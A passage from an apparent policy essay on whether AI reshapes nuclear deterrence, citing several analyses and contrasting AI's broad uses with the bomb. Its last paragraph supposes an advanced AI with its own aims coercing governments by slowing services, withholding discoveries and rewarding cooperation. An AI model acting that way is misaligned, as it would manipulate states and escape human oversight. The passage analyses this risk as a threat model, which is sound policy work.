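Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that very rapid progress could change their assessment. If an AI improved faster than countries could adapt, their weapons might be vulnerable for a short period. Those countries might not notice, because better analysis of existing intelligence would leave no visible sign. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) gives this danger more weight and argues that a large lead in AI could undermine the fear of retaliation that has limited wars between great powers.

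### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The bomb was a single weapon with one obvious use. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* compares AI to electricity instead, because AI improves many other technologies. The Modern War Institute's essay adds that the bomb's effects were immediate and visible, while societies have often taken decades to absorb technologies with such broad uses. It also notes that officials could keep nuclear weapons safe mainly by controlling people, whereas an advanced AI might have aims of its own.

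An AI that people relied on for much of their economy could apply pressure without threatening mass death. It could slow down a service, withhold a discovery or reward a government that cooperated, and it could increase the pressure gradually. Schelling thought this kind of pressure suited compellence, and the United States used it on Britain over Suez.
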